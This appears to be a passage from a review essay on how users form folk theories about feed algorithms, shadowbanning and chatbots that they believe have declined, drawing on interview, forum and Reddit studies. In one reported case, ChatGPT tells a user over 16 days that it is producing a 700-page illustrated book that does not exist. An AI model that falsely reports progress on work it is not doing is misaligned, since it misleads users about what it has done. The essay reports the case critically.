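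Bucher searched Twitter over nine months for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 people who had made them, and questioned by email the 25 who agreed. Most had experimented with the algorithm in some way. Michael, a musician (Bucher changed the names), chose the day for announcing his album and used phrases like "this is amazing!" The album got no downloads and 35 plays. Nora, a student, had concluded that a post with few or no likes in its first five minutes would drop in the feed. She posted late on weekday evenings, except Fridays, and chose her words carefully.

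Nora's rule may be true, but her evidence can't show that it is. A dull post gets few likes in the first five minutes and few afterwards, whether or not Facebook shows it to fewer people. To separate the two explanations, she would have to publish the same post twice to similar audiences and somehow vary only the early likes. Her theory is also a little hard to disprove, because if she follows all her rules and a post fails, she can decide that she misjudged the hour or the wording, as Michael could with his album.

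Users' theories can also change the feed. Lucas, an engineer, made a point of liking and commenting on friends' posts to help them spread. Bucher argues that habits like his help shape the algorithm, because Facebook's software learns from what people click. If enough people like posts because they think likes help them spread, the algorithm may come to give likes more weight.

News stories can prompt theories about a change before anyone has experienced it. On February 5, 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would rank tweets by relevance to each user instead of showing them in chronological order. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), collected the 102,827 English-language tweets that used the hashtag #RIPTwitter over the next five days. They classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software to sort the rest. Of the tweets classified by hand, 68%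 were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

Only 23% of those tweets contained a theory of what the algorithm would do, and about 70% of the theories were vague, such as that it would ruin the timeline or do whatever Facebook's did. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints. Suspicion of the company's motives was surprisingly rare, with users accusing Twitter of a cash grab in just 1.5% of the reactions.

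DeVito and colleagues call the BuzzFeed story false because Twitter did not make the change it described. Twitter did introduce a milder, optional version on February 10, as data collection ended. Either way, almost all of these people were angry about a feed they had not yet used. An outsider could have learned from the number and force of their complaints how much they valued the old timeline, but not whether Twitter had changed it. A widely shared article claiming that a chatbot has become worse could plausibly produce a similar wave of complaints, including from people who had noticed nothing.

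### How firmly people hold them

In their 2018 interviews, DeVito and colleagues also looked at whether people would revise their theories. After each participant's first arrangement of cards, they handed over more cards showing factors from earlier research that the participant hadn't mentioned, and asked for a new version. They judged 17 of the 28 theories to be flexible and 8 rigid, and could not classify the other 3. One person who had stated a theory as fact called it a guess when challenged and rebuilt it. Another trusted only personal observation and rejected every new card. A third accepted new cards only if they didn't change the original theory.

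The rigid theories came mostly from people who had watched the platform by themselves and drawn elaborate conclusions with little input from anyone else, rather than from people surrounded by others who agreed with them. This doesn't rule out that online communities also harden beliefs. The group had eight people, and the researchers interviewed people one at a time, so they could not see what happens when hundreds of users defend a theory together.

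Calling a theory "rigid" also falls well short of calling it "unfalsifiable". The interviewers presented the extra cards as things people often mention, and told anyone who asked that they did not know how the platforms really worked. The cards were therefore suggestions rather than evidence, and people could reject them without having to explain away a measurement. FeedVis came closer to confronting people with contrary evidence, and there they dropped their beliefs at once. Nobody who saw a friend's missing posts on the screen went on insisting that the friend had stopped posting. But people had never had to defend these beliefs in public, and the evidence against them was about as direct as it could be.

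### Shadowbanning

The dispute over shadowbanning most resembles the one over nerfing. On web forums around 2001, shadowbanning originally meant that a moderator let a troublesome user keep posting but hid the posts from everyone else. Platforms now more often rank a person's posts lower or leave them out of search results and recommendations. Many users call all of these practices shadowbanning.

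The companies have taken advantage of the two meanings. Inforrm (2022), a British media law blog, notes that platforms generally use the older sense when they deny shadowbanning, although most admit that they reduce the visibility of some content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing." He could have been right about the old practice while users were right about the new one. Similarly, Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models could be true even if users are right that a model has become worse.

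*Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* explains that users often cannot tell whether a platform has hidden a post or people just didn't like it. A column on the site Prasashan describes even real victims of shadowbanning as full of self-doubt. It reports that when Black Lives Matter activists accused TikTok of suppressing their posts in 2020, TikTok blamed a glitch. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that people can't adjust their behavior to avoid a penalty they don't know about. It draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that people subject to power have a right to an explanation, partly so that they can get mistakes corrected.

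Users fill the gap with their own theories. Myers West (2018) collected many from a survey of 519 people who had experienced content moderation. Savolainen (2022) studied online discussions of shadowbanning and described them as algorithmic folklore, meaning beliefs and stories about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. Such folklore can be accurate. Savolainen used it to study how people experience rules that seem to change without notice, and did not try to determine whether the platforms were hiding anyone's posts.

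Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, introduced the term "black box gaslighting" for a platform making users doubt their own perceptions of its algorithms. She argues that because people assume a platform knows its own algorithms best, its denials can undermine users' confidence in what they have learned and weaken credible criticism. She studied the dispute over shadowbanning among Instagram influencers, some of whom track their audience figures closely enough to notice a sudden drop.

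Cotter identifies a real imbalance, and the word "credible" is important to her argument. A truthful denial can also leave a user feeling foolish and unsure, so that feeling is not a sign that the company is hiding something. If users call every denial gaslighting, the term becomes another assumption that protects their theory from being disproved. The term is fair only if there is evidence, apart from the denial, that the users were right.

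### Testing Twitter's explanation

In July 2018, Twitter published a post denying that it shadowbanned anyone. It acknowledged some problems but described them as bugs or as issues it had already fixed. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested the bug explanation from outside the company.

In April 2020, the researchers used 86 machines to check more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three restrictions: leaving an account out of the suggestions that appear as someone types a name, leaving it out of search results, and replacing its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. Anyone could confirm a positive result by checking Twitter. The method could miss other kinds of restriction, so its counts were, if anything, too low.

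To test the explanation "it was a bug" statistically, the researchers had to turn it into a prediction. They assumed that a bug would affect every account with the same probability, which they set at 2.34%, the share of restricted accounts they found around randomly chosen users. They then examined each chosen user's network, which included the people that user had replied to or retweeted, the people those people had replied to or retweeted, and so on. If restrictions were random, a network of 703 accounts should contain about 16 restricted ones. One network of that size contained about 319. The probability of that happening at random is roughly 1 in 10³¹⁵, and other networks were almost as improbable.

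Restricted accounts came in clusters. An account that had interacted with a restricted one had a 9.3% chance of being restricted itself, about four times the average. Le Merrer and colleagues compared the random model with one borrowed from epidemiology, in which 1.5% of accounts start out restricted and each passes the restriction to a given neighbor with a probability of 9.55%. The second model fitted much better, partly because it had an extra parameter whose value they chose from the same data, but this advantage is far too small to explain a network like the one with 319 restricted accounts.

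But the test rejects only a bug that restricts accounts uniformly at random. A faulty spam filter that flagged accounts for replying to already flagged accounts would produce clusters by accident. A deliberate policy against certain behavior would also produce clusters, because people who behave alike tend to talk to one another. In networks around French members of parliament, only 0.50% of accounts were restricted, which is evidence against an even spread of restrictions but doesn't show whether they were intentional. The data support only the conclusion that Le Merrer and colleagues draw, which is that the restrictions did not look like a uniformly random event.

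Disclosures by the platforms later narrowed the dispute. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, writes that YouTube and Facebook have been the clearest in acknowledging that they reduce the reach of what they call "borderline content". After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he gave journalists internal documents that showed labels on individual accounts, including one that kept an account out of search results. According to the column on Prasashan, Musk may have picked examples that made conservatives look like the victims. Outsiders have also continued to measure. As its title indicates, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in the visibility of news on Facebook to changes in the algorithm.

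Users had therefore been right that platforms quietly limit some people's reach, while executives were denying that shadowbanning existed. This doesn't show that any particular user had been shadowbanned. More than 97% of accounts in the random group had none of the three restrictions, so many people who blamed a shadowban for a disappointing post must have been wrong. The disclosures also provide little evidence about the popular theories of political motive, which need evidence about which accounts a company chose and why.

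### What interviews can establish, and how feeds differ from chatbots

Interviews are good for learning what people believe, how they came to believe it, and what they do because of it. A log of Nora's clicks would show that she posts late on weekday evenings, but not that she does it to suit an algorithm. DeVito and colleagues used interviews to trace one theory through a boyfriend to Reddit.

Interviews and field studies like these can't show whether users' beliefs are true. Neither Bucher nor DeVito had access to the platforms' code, and both studied what users thought, not whether it was correct. These studies also can't show how common a belief is. Bucher chose people who had already tweeted about the algorithm, and most of DeVito's participants were students. Even if the 40 people in Eslami's study had been a random sample, the true share of users who didn't know about the filter could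 have been from about 47% to 78%. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory*, used larger samples and began by asking 3,375 people for metaphors that captured how Facebook's feed or Twitter worked. A study of that size can estimate how common a belief is among the kinds of people it recruits, but it can't follow one person's reasoning in detail.

Some of the findings should hold for chatbots, such as users' habit of starting from a company's motives. Others depend on how feeds work. What appears in a feed depends on what other people post and click, so a user can never repeat an experiment under the same conditions. A chatbot user can send the same prompt fifty times and count the failures, so home experiments with chatbots can be much better than Nora's. But few people have the patience, and a run of three or four prompts is no more informative than a few posts.

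Suspicions about a feed are easier to check afterward than suspicions about a chatbot. The posts that Facebook hid still existed on friends' pages, where FeedVis could find them, and a person who suspects a search ban can ask a friend to search for the account. Someone who thinks a chatbot was better in March can make a similar check only if someone saved its March answers.

A claim of shadowbanning is about how a platform treated one person, so a single confirmed case can prove it. Most complaints about AI models are about a decline in average quality, which one bad answer can't establish.

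## How online support forums settle on an explanation

Users can't tell from one bad answer whether a model has declined, so they compare their answers with other people's. Someone posts a complaint, others reply "same here," and somebody suggests a cause. The suggested cause gets a name, and regular members start giving newcomers that explanation as the standard answer. Researchers have studied parts of this sequence among photocopier technicians, users of open-source software, and people with illnesses that doctors dispute. Nobody seems to have followed a single complaint through all five steps, in AI communities or elsewhere, so the claim that each step leads to the next is partly a guess.

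### From one complaint to many

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani thought that people turn to one another when they want more news than official sources supply. His *Improvised news* (1966) examines how people in crises work out together what is happening. He uses "rumor" for a report or explanation that people take seriously although no authority has confirmed it, so a rumor may well be true. His encyclopedia article from the same period, available online as *Rumor* (2018), describes most rumors as honest attempts to understand an unclear situation. AI users face such a situation when a model starts to behave differently and the company has said nothing.

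Official information doesn't necessarily end speculation. In 1990, after Iben Browning had predicted a massive earthquake, researchers surveyed 1,042 randomly chosen households in Memphis, Tennessee. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) reports that people who used official sources also tended to use informal ones, as Shibutani had predicted. Worried people probably consult every source they can find. A company that posts regular updates about its models may therefore still see plenty of speculation on forums.

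The best evidence about "same here" replies comes from software support. Singh, Twidale and Rathi, in *Open Source Technical Support*, analyzed 80 finished help threads from seven websites, including those of Mozilla and the Linux desktop KDE. Each thread had at least five messages, and ordinary users gave the help. In nine threads, someone without a solution replied that they had had the same problem. The researchers concluded that such replies reassured the original poster that the software was at fault. The replies also prompted suggestions to check the bug database or tell the developers. Singh and Twidale's later paper, *The confusion of crowds* (2008), calls these "me-too" messages lightweight but useful.

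People who write "same here" may not have the same fault. In one thread, a user had installed a new version of the email program Thunderbird, which used 99% of the computer's processing power and never opened a window. The first person to reply described a "similar" problem, but theirs had appeared after a system upgrade, and their program crashed as soon as they clicked on it. The second wrote only that they were having the same problem, without saying which of the two they meant. The confusion could be greater on an AI forum, because "it got worse" can mean forgetfulness, short answers or invented facts, and many users will get bad answers on a given day by chance alone.

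A "same here" reply can also be welcome for reasons unrelated to the fault. *Long-Term Condition Self-Management Support in Online Communities*, a review of interview and observation studies, describes how people with long-term illnesses combined their symptoms into a shared identity online. Feeling believed was especially important to those whose illness had no visible signs or whose doctors doubted that it was physical. In *Illness Experiences and Attitudes towards Medication in Online Communities*, Cipolletta, Tomaino and colleagues (2020) analyzed 19 forum conversations and 14 online interviews about fibromyalgia, a disabling condition whose diagnosis is still disputed. They found that the search for recognition was the central theme. AI users have far less at stake, but someone who has just heard from a company that nothing changed may be glad of agreement too.

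### Where the cause comes from

In the mid-1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. He took their training course, watched them on service calls and listened to them talk. As Brand recounts in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Orr found that technicians solved their most baffling problems through discussion, especially by telling one another "war stories" about earlier repairs.

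In one story, a copier kept shutting down with the error code E053. The manual listed parts to replace for that code but didn't mention the dicorotrons, four components that controlled the electrical fields the machine needed to make copies. Two technicians worked on the fault for four hours. They finally ran the machine long enough for a second code, F066, to appear, which led them to the dicorotrons. One had failed, and replacing it fixed the copier. Anyone who heard this story knew to check the dicorotrons the next time E053 appeared, and could quickly find out if they weren't the cause.

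In *Design by Anecdote*, Orr and Crowfoot (1992) explain that the details of a war story support its claims and also limit where listeners should apply it. The E053 story, for example, was about copiers with a new type of circuit board. Unless the poster gives the model, date and settings, readers can apply a complaint that "Claude can't code anymore" to any bad answer. Software users leave out such details too. In 14 of the 80 threads Singh and colleagues read, helpers had to ask what system the person was using.

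Sometimes the technicians gave up on finding the cause and replaced parts until the fault went away. They called this shotgunning, and disliked it because it taught them nothing. Much of the advice on AI forums is also shotgunning, such as starting a new chat, switching models or rewording the prompt. If the next answer is better, the user can't tell whether the advice worked or the model would have given a better answer anyway. They may still recommend the fix and add a theory about why it worked.

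The people who propose causes are often no better informed than the people who ask. *Characterizing User Behaviors in Open-Source Software User Forums* (2022) found that end users started at least 86% of the threads in each of the four projects it studied. They also wrote many of the replies, although an analysis of their wording suggested that they lacked confidence. Other people can leave out that hesitation when they repeat a suggestion.

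If nobody in a group can inspect the model, the group has to choose among causes by how plausible they seem. According to Shibutani, people challenge details that don't fit an account and add others that do, so a rumor grows more convincing as it develops. His example is the German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War expecting no resistance. When the Belgian army surprised them with guerrilla tactics, they interpreted the attacks through their beliefs about French irregular fighters in 1870, and rumors spread that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder. A user who already believes that AI companies cut corners will find "they switched us to a cheaper model" just as natural.

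In *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, Bordia and Difonzo followed 14 rumors in internet discussion groups for as long as each one lasted and classified what participants wrote. Participants worked together to make sense of events, with different people taking typical roles. This supports Shibutani's view of rumor as joint problem-solving, though a group can reason together and still get the answer wrong.

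On a forum for people with multiple sclerosis, a discussion of causes became an argument about trust. *Scientific Versus Experiential Evidence* (Koschack, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2015) covers 117 threads (1,907 posts) that patients wrote on the German Multiple Sclerosis Society's forum in the second half of 2009. The threads were about a new theory that blamed the disease on poor blood flow in the veins. Five hours after the first post, someone linked to the original study, and users began to discuss placebo effects and the number of cases.

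That discussion continued without new evidence. Users found a 1986 paper with a similar idea and asked why nobody had tested it since. Some decided that vested interests had blocked the research. Paolo Zamboni, the theory's main proponent, then held a conference in Bologna, which most researchers ignored. Forum users took this as more proof that mainstream science did not serve patients, and did not discuss that only Zamboni's collaborators had taken part. By then they were arguing mostly about whether to trust scientists, fellow patients or nobody. Later studies found no causal link between the veins and the disease, and doctors reported many complications from the treatment.

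### Names and standard answers

A name makes an explanation easier to repeat, and the choice of name can lead people to treat questions as settled when nobody has investigated them. In one of the software threads, a user complained that a remote-access program was behaving oddly, and a helper pointed them to "bug 3081." The record under that number described the problem and why an official update couldn't yet fix it, but users could refer to the problem by its number without assuming a cause. The word "nerfing," by contrast, implies a symptom, a cause and an intention. Someone who replies "same here" to a post titled "Claude has been nerfed" seems to agree with all three, even if they have only noticed shorter answers.

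Names can also help people get a real problem recognized. Patients came up with the term "long COVID" on social media in 2020, and the World Health Organization acknowledged the condition in 2021. In *Contested illness and communication*, Sargeant, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 305 posts from June and July 2023 on Reddit and the Mayo Clinic's forum. Although the condition had an official name by then, patients were still discussing whether others accepted their symptoms as legitimate and how to respond to dismissive doctors.

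Barker (2008), in *Electronic support groups, patient-consumers, and medicalization*, observed an online fibromyalgia group for a year and used it to illustrate how patients, and not just doctors, can take the lead in defining a problem as medical. On a forum for people with chronic fatigue syndrome and similar illnesses, Woolie (2018) objected that Barker had assumed the patients were not really ill and were giving medical names to normal symptoms. Whether or not it is fair to Barker, the objection matters for any study of shared explanations, since people may agree because they have influenced one another or because they have the same disease. Similarly, users who agree that a model has declined may all have run into the same fault.

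None of these researchers compared discussions before and after a name caught on. A name like "nerfing" may plausibly make users hold an explanation more firmly, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

There is better evidence about standard answers. For *An AIDS-Denialist Online Community on a Russian Social Networking Service* (2014), Meylakhs, Rykov and colleagues observed a group of about 13,000 members for nine months in 2013. The group promoted the false and dangerous belief that HIV does not exist or does not cause AIDS. Newcomers with doubts asked many questions, and regulars most often told them to read the group's materials, which included 104 documents and 284 discussion threads. One regular explained that they could not answer the same questions every day.

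Ordinary support forums also reuse old explanations. Helpers in 12 of the 80 software threads pointed to a manual, a website, an earlier discussion or some other resource, and *The confusion of crowds* reports that people often reuse old help discussions. This saves effort and usually helps if the newcomer has the old problem. But a newcomer with a new problem also gets the old explanation, and if they accept it, nobody on the forum finds out that it didn't fit.

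### Whom members believe

Xerox technicians earned respect by solving hard problems, but they usually worked alone, so others heard of a success only if the technician told the story. Colleagues could test these stories in practice, because a copier would stay broken if they followed a bad one. The technicians distrusted information from Xerox until their own experience had confirmed it, which was sensible given what the manual said about E053.

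People on health forums have fewer ways to check who is right. *You get to know the people and whether they're talking sense*, an interview study, found that forum users were drawn to members whose beliefs and experiences matched their own. On forums about chronic fatigue syndrome, a formal diagnosis also made a poster more credible, though it doesn't show that the poster is right about what causes the illness. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot heavily for years may be good at noticing that it has changed but still know nothing about the company's servers.

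In the AIDS-denialist group, a newcomer's reception depended mainly on what they already believed. Members who arrived convinced often got 10 to 20 likes for a post and messages of support, while all others got between zero and three likes. Doubters met coldness or mild hostility, and one regular suggested that they start their own group. People who defended the medical consensus faced ridicule and insults, and moderators deleted most of their posts, some within an hour.

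This treatment persuaded few doubters in public. Most who argued with the regulars stayed undecided, a few thanked the group for settling their doubts, and one accepted the scientific view. Some experienced members wrote that they had once had doubts too. But because of the deletions, visitors to the page saw few informed objections.

Many newcomers started with a reasonable question. One woman's husband tested negative despite years of unprotected sex, and another woman's viral load fell without treatment. Both have medical explanations that the simplified public account leaves out. Some clinics also read patients their test results without giving them the records, which members took as a sign that doctors were hiding something. AI companies invite similar suspicion when they answer detailed complaints with a general denial and don't share the logs.

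After half a year, the multiple sclerosis forum had not settled on an explanation. It had no moderators, and the doubters stayed. They mocked the vein theory with a German idiom about chasing a new sow through the village, meaning to make a fuss over the latest novelty. Koschack and colleagues distinguished four attitudes to the theory: hostile, frustrated, wait-and-see and enthusiastic. Users seemed able to move between hostile and frustrated, or between wait-and-see and enthusiastic, but not from one pair to the other. Critics and supporters accused each other of being motivated by money.

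Moderation can also backfire when members distrust the moderators. Elsewhere on the society's website, its editors had removed patients' questions about the vein theory, and the expert's answers, from an expert chat because they were off topic. Three days later, 18 forum users were discussing whether the expert deserved to be called one.

### Who stays in the thread

Even a forum that deletes nothing can mislead readers, because people whose problem goes away have little reason to keep posting. Suppose 1,000 people complain that a chatbot forgets their instructions, and changing a setting fixes the problem for 800. Those 800 people each post once to say so and leave, while the other 200 post every week for ten weeks. The thread then contains 800 posts saying the fix works and 2,000 saying it doesn't, although it worked for four out of five people.

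These numbers are invented, and it isn't clear how strong the effect is on real forums. Singh and colleagues had no evidence on whether people used software forums for long periods or came only when they had a problem. There is some support for the effect in medicine. Koschack and colleagues thought it very likely that the forum they studied had an unusually high share of patients with a severe form of multiple sclerosis, and cited earlier research linking worse disease to more activity on patient forums.

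Some forums collect complaints in a single long thread. This keeps the rest of the forum readable and can help a company find reports, but readers of the thread see hundreds of failures and none of the successes that went with them. Upvotes may add to the problem, because people who share a complaint have more reason to open the thread and vote. On sites that sort by votes, later visitors then see the explanations those voters prefer first. Members of the AIDS-denialist group rewarded agreement with likes, but Meylakhs and colleagues did not measure whether the likes changed anyone's mind. The effects of complaint threads and upvotes on beliefs in AI forums are still only inferred.

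### When forums correct a mistake

In 2025 a user of Reddit's OpenAI forum asked how to download a 487 MB book. The user had spent two and a half months adapting stories from Indian mythology for local children, and then 16 days working with ChatGPT on an illustrated edition. ChatGPT had described a 700-page book in progress. According to PC Gamer's *'I have been fooled'*, other users mocked the poster at length but also correctly explained that ChatGPT had not been working between messages and that there was no book.

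The poster accepted this, thanked the forum for saving time and heartbreak, and decided to make the book one page at a time and not to assume a file existed before receiving it. The PC Gamer reporter then asked ChatGPT for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. It produced one sample page, then only more questions and a message that its PDF tools were temporarily unavailable.

This theory was easy to give up because it predicted a file that did not exist. Many people on the forum also knew how the product worked, and the poster was new to AI and had no reputation there to protect. A regular who had argued for months that OpenAI was weakening its models would have found it harder to write "I accept that I was fooled."

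A correct answer can also go out of date. Some AI systems now work on a task for hours without further messages, so a forum that kept telling newcomers that nothing happens between messages would sometimes mislead them.

Forums can fix small errors even when members share a grievance. In the discussion of Barker's paper, one member suggested that she had also co-written a medical review of chronic fatigue syndrome. Woolie pointed out that the first names were spelled differently, and the other member apologized. The mistake was easy to check, and correcting it did not threaten anything the members cared about.

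Rumors sometimes become more accurate as they spread. Shibutani cites Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, in which many did. The soldiers tried to check what they heard and dropped details that officials denied, and people who proved unreliable lost their place in the network. Shibutani also writes that denials usually fail, because only plausible rumors develop. The soldiers may have been an exception because mistakes could be dangerous to them and they knew who had misled them before, while few people on a large forum remember who was wrong a month ago.

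Xerox later built some of this checking into Eureka, a database where technicians shared repair tips. Each tip listed the problem, cause and solution separately and carried its author's name. A local expert helped refine it, and other technicians and engineers reviewed it before publication. In an early French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka spent about 10% less on parts and 10% less time on repairs than 40 similar technicians without it. The trial did not separate the effect of the reviewing from the effect of having the tips in one place. An AI forum could copy the format, but its members would have trouble identifying the cause of each problem.

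### What threads leave out

Saved threads are useful to study because they show who first suggested a cause, who agreed, and what happened to people who objected, which people may misremember when asked later. But most members write nothing. In the AIDS-denialist group, 4.3% of members wrote a post or comment during the period that Meylakhs and colleagues examined, and another 5% only gave likes. The page had about 381 visitors a day in one month, and the researchers say it would take a different kind of study to learn how the arguments affected silent readers.

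Posts also disappear. Meylakhs and colleagues visited at least two or three times a week and still missed some before moderators removed them. ITC.ua's *ChatGPT says it is writing a 700 page book for users* reports that the user who asked about the 487 MB book later deleted the post, although the comments survived. Someone who collected the thread afterward would have had the mockery and advice in the comments but not the question they were answering.

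Researchers' choices can remove the easy cases. Singh and colleagues wanted difficult problems, so they excluded threads with fewer than five messages, where a single reply may have solved everything. They rejected about four threads for each of the 80 they kept. Their sample is useful for studying how help goes wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. Forums also leave out users who never had a problem, so counting complaints can't show what share of all users a fault affected.

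## What chatbot users say: focus groups and collections of posts

The research on feeds and support forums is relevant to AI only if chatbot users reason in a similar way. Researchers have begun to find out whether they do by talking with them, reading chat logs and collecting posts. The findings are mostly about what users believe and when they complain, because the researchers did not measure how believers respond to contrary evidence.

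### How users think chatbots work

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyzes focus group discussions in which laypeople explained how chatbots like ChatGPT work. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like, and what users can expect of it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used chatbots.

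Social media users also relied heavily on what they had seen themselves, but chatbot users have more jargon to misunderstand. Someone who thinks "machine learning" means that a chatbot learns from every conversation could conclude that it got worse because other people taught it badly, although the model's weights don't change while people use it. Focus groups are good at bringing out this kind of reasoning. But participants hear one another, so the whole group can adopt one person's analogy. People may also reason differently when they discuss chatbots in general than when one has just ruined their work.

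In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what people typed. They started with a catalog of possible misconceptions that grew out of a workshop of about 45 software engineering researchers. They then read 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat chatbot could not open web pages, run code or accept files, so a user who pasted in a link and asked about the page had probably misunderstood what it could do. The researchers found signs of mistaken beliefs about the chatbot's web access, its ability to run code, when its training data ended, non-text output, and its access to the user's own computer.

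They call these "potential" misconceptions because a user may paste in a link to see what happens. A belief can also be right about one product and wrong about another. OpenAI let paying GPT-4 users run Python code in 2023, first as an option and later by default, so people who moved between chatbots could easily expect too much. Users could quickly discover the mistake if the failure were visible, but a model can write a plausible summary of a page it never opened.

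The catalog also lists mistakes that could encourage a theory of decline. It cites an earlier study in which students were "alarmed to find that resubmitting the same prompt could generate different programs". People who expect identical answers will mistake ordinary variation for a change in the model. Some users may also believe that a chatbot can't be wrong about itself. If they suspect routing and ask "Which model are you?", they may get a false answer and take it as proof of routing.

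### Complaints around model releases

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, from October 2022 to December 2025. The researchers used a language model to find the roughly 364,000 posts that mentioned an AI company or model and to label each post's themes. If a post mentioned only one model, the language model also labeled the writer's attitude toward it. Of these posts, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

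The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, mostly replacing neutral posts. Google's trend was similar but milder. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%. Meta's models also gained positive posts, while xAI and DeepSeek showed no clear trend over about a year. Anthropic's users accused it of weakening its models during this period too, so such accusations can persist while opinion of a company improves.

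The researchers also compared equal periods before and after each release. One theme, posts that mentioned a drop in a model's quality, speed or reliability, became more common after three major releases, as these changes in percentage points show.

| Release | Days compared on each side | Positive posts | Negative posts | Posts mentioning a decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 46 | −3.5 | +10.3 | +9.3 |
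| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | −0.5 | +6.4 | +6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 104 | +3.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |

New releases don't always provoke complaints. The negative share fell by 10.5 points after Claude 4, which came out together with wider access to Claude Code. Complaints of decline can also grow without overall opinion becoming more negative, as happened after Gemini 2.5.

Some complaints referred to real changes. GPT-5 had replaced a model that many people preferred. Google switched Gemini to a new version on May 6, 2025, and one user wrote that it was worse at everything except coding. Claude Opus 4.1 had the fault in late August 2025 that Anthropic later acknowledged. Anthropic also introduced weekly usage limits at about that time, which interrupted people's work.

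As soon as Opus 4.1 came out, one Claude user advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse in a few weeks. Saving old answers is sensible, but people tend to save the impressive ones, which make an average answer look like a decline. The model did get worse about three weeks later. Anthropic attributed this to a faulty software update, in which case the prediction came true even though the theory behind it was wrong. Anyone who remembered the advice would still have found the theory more convincing afterward.

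After Anthropic announced that it had fixed the fault, another user replied that the decline was continuing and that the denial was more worrying than the bug. The user may have been right, since a company can close an incident too early, or the reply may have been the start of an unfalsifiable theory. Readers can't tell which from the study, because it includes only the post and not how the user responded to later evidence.

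### How many complaints are about decline

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Among 5,568 requests for help, the share about ChatGPT not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. Over the same period, the share seeking how-to instructions or guidance fell from 61% to 26%.

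The whole rise in the first figure could come from people no longer needing to ask how to use ChatGPT, rather than from ChatGPT failing more often. If no post belonged to both groups, then with the how-to questions excluded, posts about ChatGPT not working made up 44% of requests in January 2023 (17 out of 39) and 43% in November 2025 (32 out of 74). Dai and colleagues attribute the shift to users forming firmer expectations as they gained experience.

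Dai and colleagues also point out that people usually post about things that are new or upsetting. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Yet a study of ChatGPT usage that they cite found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Forum posts can make a rare use or fault look common, but Dai and colleagues argue that usage figures alone can understate how much a product affects people.

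*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit posts and comments from November 2022 to June 2025 about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Software extracted about 32,000 reports of risks and sorted them using a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most reports (58%) were about whether the chatbot was accurate and dependable.

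About 4.5% of all reports, or some 1,400, were complaints about decline, slightly more than were about hallucinations (invented facts or sources). Performance getting worse over time accounted for 2.2% of all reports, other performance degradation for 1.8%, and degradation from quantization for 0.4%. The quantization reports are not all accusations against companies, because the forums included r/LocalLLaMA, where many people knowingly run quantized models on their own computers.

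The 4.5% is a share of reported risks, so it doesn't measure how many users noticed a decline. It also depends on how Li, Ma and colleagues collected the data. They took top-ranking posts, which favors popular complaints, but dropped comments of ten words or fewer, which would remove most "same here" replies. The larger figures around releases don't contradict the 4.5%, because they count posts instead of risks and cover the weeks when complaints were most likely.

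### Losing a familiar model

People may also protest because a company has taken away a model they like, whether or not the replacement is worse. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users experienced the removal as their companion's death and expressed grief and betrayal. These users did not need a folk theory to know that something had changed. Experiencing the change as a death also differs from seeing it as suppression, because a suppressed companion would still exist behind the restriction and might come back.

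A similar protest followed when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People campaigned on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, and two researchers coded them by hand. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some posts did both, and 59% fit none of the study's ten codes.

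Posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights more often than other posts did (27.7% compared with 14.9%). The figure was 52% among posts that called the change "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief and attachment were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai treats these results as associations, since people who write about being forced may be more inclined to talk about rights anyway.

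The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so they represent a small group of committed protesters. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts from the movement. Roughly 30% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o or OpenAI's response to them, 11% concerned collective action, and 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance.

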